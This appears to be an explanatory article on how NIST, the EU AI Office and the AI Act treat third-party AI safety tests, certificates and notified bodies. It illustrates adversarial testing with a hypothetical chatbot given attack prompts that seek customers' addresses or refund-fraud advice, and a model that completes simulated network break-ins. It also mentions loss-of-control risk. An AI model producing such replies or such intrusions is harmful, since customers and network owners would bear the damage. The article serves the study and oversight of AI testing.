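# How standards bodies and regulators recognise third-party AI safety tests: NIST and the EU AI Office

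## What a test, an audit, a certificate and an accreditation each establish

In third-party AI safety testing, an organisation that neither built nor uses an AI product checks it for dangerous or unwanted behaviour. Companies and non-profits both do this, and a test is commercial if someone pays the tester. The tester usually writes a report on what it tried and what happened. Public bodies in the United States and the European Union have given very few of these reports any official effect, and people who work on AI policy disagree about whether they should.

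The terms used in that disagreement are older than AI. Manufacturers of radios, children's toys and electrical goods have long had to show that their products meet requirements, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) maintain the terms for doing so. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020) contains the current definitions. It defines its umbrella term, conformity assessment, as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". The thing assessed can be a product, a process, a set of data, a person or a whole organisation. A specified requirement is a need or expectation that somebody has stated. Most AI safety tests differ from certification because they have no stated requirement to check against.

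### A chatbot and 1,000 attack prompts

In a hypothetical case, a firm that sells a customer-service chatbot to online shops pays a commercial tester to send it 1,000 attack prompts. These are messages written to provoke replies the chatbot should refuse to give, such as another customer's home address or advice on faking a refund claim. The tester records 12 unsafe replies. Its report gives the chatbot's version, the test dates, how the tester wrote the prompts, the rule for calling a reply unsafe, and the result of 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%.

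This is a test in the strict sense. ISO/IEC define testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure, and the tester has determined one, the rate of unsafe replies. The test does not establish whether 1.2% is good enough. The tester may add an opinion on that, since the ISO/IEC definition allows comments in a test report, but the opinion does not turn the report into a certificate. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states that testing can be the basis for a formal statement of conformity but does not include one.

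Strictly, the figure also covers only the 1,000 prompts tested, on that version, in that week, because the tester chose the prompts instead of drawing them at random from a larger set of attacks. With a random draw, the usual 95% interval would put the chatbot's true rate on the larger set between roughly 0.7% and 2.1%.

A certificate needs several things beyond the report, including a written requirement. Assessors would interpret "The chatbot must be safe" differently, but they could check "Unsafe replies to the published prompt set must not exceed 2%." The requirement also has to cover the right things. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a standard meant to ensure a coffee pot's electrical safety falls short if it covers the cord but not the heating element. A chatbot standard might have the same gap if it includes attack prompts but doesn't test whether the chatbot invents refund policies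 when ordinary customers ask questions.

The result depends heavily on the pass mark. Judged by its measured rate, the chatbot passes at 2% and fails at 1% on the same report. The top of the interval, 2.1%, is over the limit even at 2%, so whoever writes the requirement has to settle in advance whether the measured rate or the top of the interval counts.

The method also has to be repeatable. A second laboratory, testing the same version with the same prompts and rule for what is unsafe, should get a result near 12. A chatbot can answer one prompt differently on different tries, so the method has to fix the number of attempts, the settings, and who or what judges the replies. The laboratory has to be competent to follow the method, and someone other than its client has to be able to check whether it is.

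ISO/IEC divides the decision that follows a test into steps that a test report leaves out. Someone reviews whether the testing was suitable and adequate, concludes whether it demonstrated conformity, and then issues a statement, which the standard calls an attestation. This is a declaration if the firm issues it about its own chatbot, and certification if an independent third party issues it. Carnahan and Phelps would reserve declarations for cases where a failure does little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with it.

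A third-party tester must be independent of the firm and have no interest as a user of the chatbot. An outside consultant who works on the firm's behalf and under its control is still a first party. A chain of shops that tests the chatbot before buying it is a second party, and ISO/IEC also class consumer-protection regulators as second parties because they represent users. A fee does not by itself make the tester a first party, because independence means freedom from control. ISO/IEC define impartiality separately, as objectivity about the outcome, and it is harder to show when the client is paying.

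Some certifiers also check a product after it changes. Suppose the firm replaces the chatbot's language model with a newer one. The report on the old version is still accurate but of little use to a shop that buys the new one. A certifier that runs surveillance, the ISO/IEC term for repeating an assessment to keep a statement valid, has to test again and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the chatbot no longer meets the requirement. For radio transmitters in the US, for example, private certifiers approved by the Federal Communications Commission take samples from suppliers or the market, test them and file a yearly report on the results.

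Even with all of this behind it, a certificate is not in itself a legal guarantee, as ISO/IEC note, and it can be no more demanding than the requirement it is based on.

### Checking the firm, and checking the checkers

In an audit, the auditor gathers records and other information and judges how far they meet requirements set beforehand. Products can be audited, but in the familiar kind of audit the auditor examines a management system, which is the way an organisation runs its own affairs. An auditor at the chatbot firm would check whether it logs unsafe replies, who is responsible for fixing them, and whether anyone signs off a new version before release. Unlike a test, these checks don't measure how often the chatbot gives unsafe replies. The firm could do well on all three and still sell a chatbot that gives 12 unsafe replies in 1,000, or keep no records and have a chatbot that gives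 none.

Buyers easily confuse certificates for organisations with certificates for products. ISO 9001 (quality management) and ISO 27001 (information security management) certificates apply to organisations. "ISO 27001 certified" in a chatbot supplier's brochure means that an auditor found the supplier's security management in order, but the certificate does not cover what the chatbot tells customers.

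In an inspection, an inspector examines an item and determines whether it meets detailed requirements or, using professional judgement, general ones. Carnahan and Phelps call inspection more subjective than testing. They add that its findings generally apply only to the items inspected or the batch they came from.

Each kind of body has a standard of its own to meet, and these numbers recur throughout the debate about AI testing:

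| Body | What it establishes | Standard for the body |
|---|---|---|
| Testing laboratory | A measured characteristic of the item it received | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Inspection body | Whether an examined item meets requirements, often by judgement | ISO/IEC 17020 |
| Management-system certifier | Whether an organisation's way of working meets requirements | ISO/IEC 17021-1 |
| Product certifier | Whether a product, process or service meets requirements | ISO/IEC 17065 |
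| Accreditation body | Whether a laboratory or certifier is fit for specific work | ISO/IEC 17011 |

Accreditation is a judgement of the organisation that does the checking, not of the product it checks. An accreditation body assesses a laboratory's competence, impartiality and consistency for named activities, so a laboratory accredited to test cables is not accredited to test chatbots. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity Assessment Vocabulary Released* describes one such body in the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board, which accredits laboratories to ISO/IEC 17025 and product certifiers to ISO/IEC 17065. NIST also runs a laboratory accreditation programme.

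No higher body accredits the accreditation bodies. Carnahan and Phelps explain that these bodies attest to their own compliance with 17011, which is a first-party declaration. Peer assessment, in which staff of similar bodies evaluate one another's organisations, adds some outside scrutiny.

### Model and system

The chatbot in the example is a system built around a language model. The firm licensed the model from a large developer, then added written instructions, the shops' returns policies, a filter that blocks some replies, and a chat window. The EU's AI Act also distinguishes models from systems, though loosely. JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI* points out that the Act has no general definition of an AI model, but its recitals treat a model as an essential part of a system that becomes a system itself only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface.

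A test of the model measures something different from a test of the chatbot. If the tester sent the same 1,000 prompts straight to the licensed model, with no filter or instructions, it might count 80 unsafe replies, or 300. That count would help show what the model can be made to do, while the chatbot's 12 help show what a shop's customers would encounter. Government testers often want the model figure. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers frequently give the US government's AI testing centre versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure capabilities relevant to national security. A poor result for the model does not show that the chatbot is unsafe. The model may be unsafe in other products even if the chatbot does well, because other firms will build it into products with different filters or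 none.

Companies and regulators can disagree about where a model ends and the system begins. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes the case of Clearview AI, a US company whose facial recognition system learned from up to three billion images. Regulators objected to the system on privacy grounds. Clearview answered that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the database of faces. The company continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Differences in privacy law explain most of that outcome, as the paper notes, so the case is better evidence that companies will argue over the boundary than that the boundary determines the outcome.

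### Two public bodies with very different powers

NIST is a measurement agency inside the US Department of Commerce. Its web page *Super intelligence* (2017, last revised September 2026), titled with President Trump's preferred term for AI, lists its work as research, testing and evaluation, guidelines and standards, and helping others apply good practice. NIST also prepares early texts of standards, which it calls zero drafts. According to Executive Gov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, these go into a standard-setting process led by the private sector. NIST's testing centre, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 under agreements with developers. The centre has $10 million a year, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press,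 describes the companies' cooperation as voluntary. NIST cannot compel developers to hand over a model or follow its guidance.

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build on. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on these providers, and *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates its first formal requests to 24 August. It can demand access to the most advanced models, although *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted only 36 staff in the unit that would evaluate them. The Commission can fine providers. A July 2026 amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, added powers over certain AI systems, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*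 (2026) lists inspections and periodic penalty payments among the Office's tools. The Office has exclusive authority over systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and over systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* sets out the exceptions, which include law enforcement and border management. The invented chatbot falls outside this authority because the firm licensed its model from another developer, so the firm answers to national authorities while the model's developer answers to the AI Office.

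### Recognition, from weak to strong

Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, defines recognition as acknowledging that a result from another person or body is valid (*recognition*, 2013). Two laboratories can recognise each other's work in this sense without any government involvement. In arguments about AI testing, the word usually means, more narrowly, that a public body gives a test a defined official effect. These effects vary widely and can be ranked by how far the public body commits itself in advance.

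The weakest form of recognition is a mention in guidance. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, encourages organisations to test their systems. A chatbot firm could point to its test report as a sign that it had followed this advice, but no official would have to read the report.

A regulator goes further when it accepts a report as evidence. It then takes the report into account when judging whether a company has met a duty, but can still find the report too weak. The AI Office has begun to work out whose reports should be accepted in this way. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence of external evaluators of models with systemic risk, the AI Act's class for the most capable models. If a national authority investigated the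 firm, the chatbot's 12 unsafe replies would be evidence in the same way, alongside complaints and the firm's own logs.

A public buyer can also make a test a condition of purchase. Firms that never sell to government can ignore this condition, but for those that do, it may matter more than any law. Edwards reports that the NIST centre has a partnership with the General Services Administration, the main US federal purchasing agency, on ways to evaluate AI systems. The partnership is groundwork for such a condition, but the agency would still have to write it into its contracts.

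Presumption of conformity is a rule of EU law. When the European standards bodies write a standard at the Commission's request and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. An authority that disagrees has to show why. A test report therefore helps only if the tester used the standard's methods and pass marks. The chatbot tester used its own prompts, so its report would not help the firm gain the presumption. The larger difficulty for AI is that the standards are late. According to Legal 500, lawmakers gave this as a reason for postponing the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems. The duties were postponed to December 2027 for systems used in areas such as recruitment and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

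The strongest form is a certificate that a public body relies on. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration relies on certificates for products used in workplaces. It recognises the private laboratories that issue them, requires those laboratories to meet both 17025 and 17065, and audits them afterwards. For some products, EU law gives a comparable job to notified bodies, organisations that member states designate to carry out conformity assessments. A company can issue a certificate for the chatbot, but unless an authority has agreed to act on it, the certificate has less official effect than a sentence in a NIST guide.

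## The case for certifying AI systems against formal standards

When a commercial tester reports 12 unsafe replies in 1,000, each buyer and official who reads the report has to decide alone whether that is good enough. Supporters of certification want that question settled earlier and for everyone. Experts would publish a requirement, someone would check the product against it before sale, and authorities would agree in advance to act on the result. The EU's AI Act includes a process of this kind for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Supporters include the lawmakers who wrote the Act, the European standards bodies, and certification firms such as Germany's TÜV companies, which already assess other products under EU law and would gain work from AI certification.

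Much of the case for formal standards rests on consistency. Suppose a firm sells CV-screening software to employers in Spain and Poland. Without a common standard, the authorities in Madrid and Warsaw could each form their own view of how accurate the software must be, and the firm might have to pay for two sets of tests. Lawmakers made this argument in July 2026 when they amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). In its recitals, the reasons that precede the binding text, they argue that standards reduce duplicate testing and paperwork, cut costs for small companies and make it less likely that countries will apply the rules differently. EVS, the Estonian standards body, adds that a standard gives companies legal certainty and a concrete framework.

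Supporters also have a good reason to want the check before sale. A job applicant whom the software wrongly rejects will probably never learn that software was involved, and she cannot see that it rejects people like her more often than others. Complaints and fines would therefore miss many cases like hers. In *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the two main European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, promise consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI, and they stress that their standard turns legal requirements into verifiable processes.

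How much of this the AI Act delivers depends on who verifies compliance, which for most high-risk systems is the company selling them.

### Which systems are high-risk

A system can enter the high-risk class in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The CV-screening software falls under employment. Annex I lists products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and the product's own law requires a third-party assessment.

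The Omnibus narrowed the Annex I group. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. Lawmakers also removed machinery from the main regime and told the Commission to write matching AI requirements into the machinery law by August 2028.

The company, which the Act calls the provider, first decides for itself whether its system is high-risk. It can conclude, without an outsider's prior agreement, that a system in an Annex III area poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk. It must document that conclusion before sale and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask to see the reasoning. The customer-service chatbot in the earlier example would almost certainly fall outside both groups, so a firm could not get an AI Act certificate for it even if it wanted one.

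### From legal duties to standards

A provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, allow for human oversight and make sure the system is appropriately accurate. The word "appropriately" is too vague to test a product against, so the Commission asked the standards bodies to supply the detail. CEN and CENELEC gave the work to their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21). The table matches the main duties to the committee's work. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

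| Duty on the provider | Article | JTC 21 document |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks | 9 | prEN 18228 |
| Govern data and deal with bias | 10 | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 |
| Write technical documentation | 11 | Annex IV of the Act lists the contents |
| Keep logs, inform users, allow human oversight | 12 to 14 | prEN 18229, part 1 |
| Achieve accuracy and robustness | 15 | prEN 18229, part 2 |
| Protect against attack | 15 | prEN 18282 |
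| Run a quality management system | 17 | EN 18286, in print since July 2026 |

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, reproduces Article 40, which establishes the presumption of conformity. The presumption applies only to the requirements a standard covers, so a provider that follows a standard on logging gains no presumption on accuracy. Providers may demonstrate compliance without following the standards, but they then lose the presumption.

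EN 18286 is the first standard to complete this process. DIN (2026), the German standards body, opened the draft to public comment until 20 April 2026. According to iTeh Standards' *EN 18286* (2026), the formal vote closed on 11 June. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, dates the adoption to 12 July and the Official Journal citation to 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication at the end of July and describes it as part of a broader suite, though no other part was in print at that point.

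EN 18286 is a quality management standard for AI providers in any sector. It covers the provider's processes, including how it handles risk, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Like ISO 9001, it applies to the organisation and doesn't set an acceptable error rate for its products. The draft standards on accuracy, bias and robustness matter more to anyone who wants a test result to count towards a certificate.

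A further difficulty is that Article 40, read literally, does not clearly grant the presumption for quality management, the subject of the first harmonised standard under the Act. For high-risk systems, the article's first paragraph grants the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's third chapter, which means Articles 8 to 15. The European Commission's request to the standards bodies similarly described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. Quality management is in Article 17, which belongs to Section 3. Lawmakers seem to have assumed that the presumption extends to it, since the paragraph that the Omnibus added to Article 40 refers to a presumption for Sections 2 and 3 together. An authority would also find it awkward to dismiss a standard that the Commission had requested, reviewed and cited, but the wording could still matter in a dispute.

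If the standards bodies don't deliver, Article 41 lets the Commission write the detail itself in common specifications. The Commission must first have asked for a standard, and the bodies must have refused, missed the deadline, departed from the request or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard in the Official Journal and none expected within a reasonable time. The Commission consults an advisory forum, and a committee of member-state representatives then examines the draft.

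Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards but are harder to ignore, because a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. Article 40 imposes no such duty for standards. Once a harmonised standard on the same subject is cited in the Official Journal, the Commission must repeal the overlapping specification. Supporters of certification can point to the Commission's power to adopt common specifications when critics complain that the scheme depends on slow committees. In the July 2026 recitals, however, lawmakers listed common specifications as late, along with the standards they are supposed to replace.

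### Who checks the system

Under Article 43, either the provider or a notified body assesses a high-risk system before it goes on sale. Assessment by the provider is known as internal control.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, where the provider applies harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics, where none exist or the provider applies only part of them | A notified body |
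| The other seven areas in Annex III | The provider |
| AI in Annex I products | Whoever the product's own law names |

Under internal control, the CV-screening firm carries out the three checks listed in Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its technical documentation to see whether the software meets the requirements, and verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the software after sale match that documentation. In ISO/IEC terms, this is a first-party assessment that ends in a declaration. The same applies to software that marks exams, scores people for credit or helps a court research the law.

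By Carnahan and Phelps's test, credit scoring and recruitment are poor candidates for a supplier's declaration of conformity. A failure can do serious harm, and penalties and recalls work only if someone notices the failure, which a rejected applicant usually can't. The argument for certification is therefore also an argument against much of the AI Act as it stands. But the Commission can move any of the seven areas now under internal control to assessment by a notified body without a new law, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

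Biometric systems are the only Annex III uses that can need a notified body, and the Omnibus names three types: remote identification, categorisation of people, and emotion recognition. For example, a company that sells face-recognition cameras to stadiums for spotting banned fans can assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications for the requirements in Section 2. EN 18286 doesn't cover those requirements, so applying it alone isn't enough. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

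Whether AI in a product needs a third-party assessment depends on the law covering that product. Some of these laws let a manufacturer avoid the assessment by applying harmonised standards in full. The Omnibus keeps that option for products with high-risk AI only if the manufacturer also applies AI standards or common specifications that cover every Section 2 requirement. According to the recitals, adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to hire a notified body.

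Supporters of certification therefore have mixed reasons to want the standards they are waiting for. More standards would make certificates more meaningful, but also less common in cases like that of the face-recognition company, which must go to a notified body until standards exist and can then choose to check itself.

When a system under the AI Office's exclusive authority needs a third-party assessment, the Office is responsible for it. The Commission must assign the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf, and the provider pays that body directly. If the body does the work badly, the Commission can withdraw the task at once. These assessments will mainly concern biometrics, because lawmakers excluded AI in Annex I products from the Office's authority over a developer's own systems. The rules for general-purpose models themselves are separate, with a code of practice that carries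 no presumption of conformity.

### What a notified body does

The stadium-camera company applies to one notified body of its choice and declares that it has not submitted the same application to another. This rule, in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, makes it harder for a company to apply to several assessors and use the most favourable result. Notified bodies must also tell each other about certificates they have refused or withdrawn.

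In the assessment, the notified body first examines the company's quality management system and gives a reasoned decision on whether it satisfies Article 17. It then examines the AI system's technical documentation. Where necessary, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if appropriate. It can ask for more evidence or order further tests. If the company's tests don't satisfy it, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself.

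It can also ask for the trained model and its parameters, but it must give its reasons, and every other reasonable means of verification must first have fallen short. Many commercial testers work with whatever access their client allows, so this power is a substantial argument for certification. However, a company could spend a long time arguing that some other reasonable means remained.

If the system conforms, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the system and states any conditions. If not, the body refuses the certificate and explains why. If the training data is at fault, the company has to retrain the system before it can apply again. After certification, the body periodically audits the company's quality management system and may run more tests on the certified system. Most of these powers also apply when a notified body assesses AI inside a medical device or another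 Annex I product.

### Where a laboratory's report goes

A commercial laboratory's report enters this process through the technical file. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the file to include the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, possible discriminatory effects, the test logs, and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. The stadium-camera company might pay a laboratory to measure how often its system confuses one fan with another, and whether it does so more often for Black fans than for white ones. The company would then put the laboratory's dated and signed report in the file.

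Under internal control, the company reads the test report and decides for itself whether the result is good enough. It keeps the report as evidence, and an authority sees it only on request. Under the other route, a notified body outside the company reads the report, and can reject it and test again. The Act gives a paid laboratory's report no more weight than the company's own test log. Still, an assessor may well trust a competent outsider more, so the company has good reason to commission a report that an assessor will accept the first time.

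The notified body may also subcontract tests to a laboratory if the provider agrees, but it remains fully responsible for the results. The laboratory must meet the same legal requirements as the body, including a ban on consultancy that would compromise its independent judgement. A laboratory that had helped the company improve its cameras would therefore have difficulty joining the official assessment of those cameras.

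Cybersecurity is the one area where the Act already gives outside certificates a defined effect of their own. Under Article 42, a system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them, once the scheme has been cited in the Official Journal. The Omnibus added a link to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for connected products, so a system that meets the relevant conditions there also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Supporters of certification could ask for the same treatment of certificates for robustness or bias, but they would first need schemes that measure those things reliably.

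### Certificates and the CE mark

A certificate lasts up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for AI in an Annex I product. The notified body can extend it after a reassessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider doesn't fix the problem in time, the notified body can suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate. The provider can appeal. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning after sale, changes the provider described in advance in the technical file don't count as substantial.

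Whichever route it takes, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and keeps it for ten years. By signing, it takes responsibility for the system's compliance, even if a notified body has issued a certificate. It then adds the CE mark, which is also used on products such as toys and kettles, or a digital version for an online service.

If a notified body was responsible for assessing a product, its identification number follows the letters "CE". The mark otherwise looks the same, and few buyers will know to look for the number. The stadium cameras might carry "CE" and a number. The CV-screening software would carry "CE" alone because the provider checked its own work, so an employer would be wrong to take the mark for an independent safety certificate.

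### Becoming a notified body

A certification firm applies for designation to the notifying authority in its own country. It must be independent of the providers it assesses, have enough staff who know the relevant kinds of AI, protect confidential information and normally carry liability insurance. The Commission and other member states have two weeks to object if the firm proves this with an accreditation certificate, or two months if it relies on other documents. The Commission gives each notified body a number and publishes the list. Firms outside the EU can qualify only under an agreement between the EU and their country.

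The Omnibus added codes that limit what each body may assess. Separate sets of codes identify the product law, the type of biometric system and the technology. Generative AI has its own technology code, and AI agents fall under a code for emerging technologies. A body that is competent to assess a scanner which finds tumours by comparing images won't automatically be allowed to assess one that writes its findings with a language model. The codes are a sensible response to the worry that firms with long experience of lifts and pacemakers will certify software they don't understand. They also mean that the number of listed bodies could overstate the capacity to assess any one kind of AI.

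To speed up designation, lawmakers let bodies already designated under product law submit a single application covering both that law and the AI Act, where the product law provides for one. In the meantime, these bodies can assess high-risk AI in the products they cover if their earlier designation examined their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

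That deadline comes about six months before the duties on AI in products take effect. Certification firms will have to hire AI specialists and prepare applications before any manufacturer has to buy their services. Some firms may wait. Medical device makers have already faced a shortage of notified bodies under their own law.

### The delay

The Omnibus moved the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. Lawmakers blamed late standards and countries that had been slow to set up their authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. They concluded in the recitals that keeping the original date would raise costs too much. A country without a working notifying authority can't designate assessors, so the shortage of assessors had grown alongside the shortage of standards.

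Supporters of certification can reasonably defend the delay. If the rules had applied in August 2026, the stadium-camera company would have needed a notified body to judge its system against requirements that had no agreed measurements. Two assessors could have reached opposite conclusions, which standards are meant to prevent.

The delay matters more than the new dates suggest. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is covered only if its design changes significantly. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model, it can keep selling identical units without any assessment. Public authorities' systems are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A firm that launches CV-screening software in November 2027 and doesn't change the design could sell it to private employers for years without checking it against the Act. Software companies rarely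 leave a design unchanged for that long, so the exemption may end quickly for many of them, and it will last longest for the products that get the fewest updates.

The Commission must publish guidance by August 2027 on how the AI rules fit with existing product laws. It must also ask the standards bodies for further standards that let a manufacturer satisfy both at once. These standards should reduce duplicate work, as lawmakers intended, but they also create more work for committees that are already behind.

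### Private committees and public questions

Critics of this route object to who writes the standards. CEN and CENELEC are private associations of national standards bodies, and their technical committees rely on experts who volunteer or whose employers pay for their time. Large companies can keep staff on a committee for years more easily than a trade union or a small charity can, yet the Act gives the committee's text legal weight. The documents also cost money, with DIN listing the German draft of EN 18286 from 149.80 euros.

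The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, questioned the Commission about this objection, asking about its part in reviewing the AI standards, how open the process was, and who could take part. The Commission replied that it reviews the finished standards and publishes the citation only after a positive assessment. On this account, a public institution makes the final decision on what the committee proposes.

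The law requires participants in standardisation to seek a balanced representation of interests. ANEC, the European consumer organisation for standards, says through CEN-CENELEC that its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and argued for clear requirements to protect consumers. The Commission can also replace a standard that neglects fundamental rights with common specifications, and an authority can still rebut the presumption of conformity.

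These safeguards are real, but they are weakest when they matter most, at the Commission's review. That review comes after years of drafting, and rejecting a standard would reopen the work while companies and governments wait for it. Lawmakers have already moved the deadline once, which adds to the pressure on the Commission to accept a flawed text. ANEC's support for EN 18286 is good evidence that consumers had a voice in it, but a quality management standard is also the easiest of the set for a consumer group to support, because it doesn't have to set a limit on unfairness.

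The later standards will be harder. Suppose the CV-screening software wrongly rejects 8% of qualified men and 11% of qualified women. Engineers can measure the three-point gap and its uncertainty, but they have no special authority to decide whether an employer may accept it, because that is a question about discrimination. If JTC 21 writes a maximum gap into a standard, a private committee will in effect have decided the question for much of Europe. If the standard only requires providers to choose a limit and document their reasons, each company will decide for itself, and a certificate would show that the provider had a limit but not that the limit was fair.

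## The case for outside evaluation judged by a regulator

In the EU, a public authority decides what is acceptable for the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Act provides no certificate for these models. Their providers test them, usually bring in outside testers too, and report to the AI Office, which judges whether the providers have met their legal duties. The Office can use an outside laboratory's report as evidence but isn't bound by it.

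The first argument for having a regulator judge outside evaluations is that it need not wait for standards. Late standards delayed the rules for high-risk systems, but a regulator can work without them, so the duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 with no harmonised standard in place. Suppose the developer of the language model inside the shops' chatbot plans to release a more capable successor, and a laboratory finds that it completes 9 of 50 simulated break-ins to company networks. No committee has agreed how many break-ins are too many, but an official can still ask how well defended the networks were, whether the laboratory tested the model with its safeguards off, and what the developer changed after reading the report.

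The arrangement also leaves the decision to Commission officials, who answer to the European Parliament and the EU's courts. How much help a model may give someone hacking into computer networks is a political question, like the acceptable gap between men's and women's rejection rates in the CV-screening example. The officials can also consider evidence beyond the test, such as a serious incident that no laboratory foresaw.

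The drawback for companies is uncertainty. Without a presumption of conformity, a provider that hires a laboratory to test its model learns whether the test was adequate only if the AI Office reacts.

### From Article 55 to the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission says this threshold is under review.

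Article 55 contains four duties. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model do something dangerous). It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a provider can rely on a code of practice to show that it complies. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission that it has another adequate way of complying.

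Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice over nine months, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* applies only to models with systemic risk.

Article 55 doesn't mention outside testers. One of the Act's recitals says that adversarial testing can be either internal or independent and external, as appropriate, and the Code makes outside testing a commitment. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), however, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, describes the use of external experts to test very capable models as an obligation of the AI Act itself.

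For companies that signed the Code, the difference hardly matters. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers outside tests. Meta has not signed. Article 55 still binds Meta, but the company could argue that using its own testers is enough to comply. The Commission would then have to show that the state of the art now includes outside testing. It could make a good case, since most of Meta's large competitors have committed to outside testing, but no formal decision has yet settled the point.

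Signing the Code doesn't make it law. A signatory that ignores one of its commitments has not automatically broken the Act. It mainly loses its easiest way of showing that it complied, although the Commission must also take commitments made in the Code into account when it sets a fine.

### What Appendix 3.5 requires

A signatory must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market, and again if something later undermines its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. The Code names four risks every assessment must cover: loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The signatory adds any others it identifies.

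Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators to test the model for these risks, in addition to the provider's own staff. The requirement applies to each risk separately. The laboratory that ran the 50 break-ins covers cyberattacks, but the provider still needs an evaluator who understands biological weapons.

The evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk and experience of testing models. They need suitable information security, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. "Independent" means they don't depend on the provider financially, operationally or through management, and the provider doesn't control their conclusions. The definition doesn't forbid the provider from paying them. A laboratory that earns 5% of its income from the provider would probably qualify and one that earns 90% probably wouldn't, but the Code doesn't set a threshold.

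The provider has to give the evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, access includes the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and its chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before answering). Under the Code, 20 business days is a suitable minimum evaluation time for most risks and methods. The provider may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts and results without the evaluators' express permission, which makes it harder to prepare its next model for the same questions.

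The signatory defines its own measurable risk tiers and decides whether the risk is acceptable after allowing for a safety margin, so a test result alone is neither a pass nor a fail. Suppose its tier for serious cyber risk starts at a 20% success rate in breaking into simulated networks, and the model succeeds in 9 of 50 attempts, or 18%. With so few attempts, the usual 95% interval would run from about 10% to 31% if they were a fair sample of such networks. The signatory might call the result acceptable. The AI Office might object that the true rate could easily be above 20%, which leaves no safety margin, or that the 20% threshold was too generous to begin with. If a standard had set that threshold, a certifier would have no grounds to object to it.

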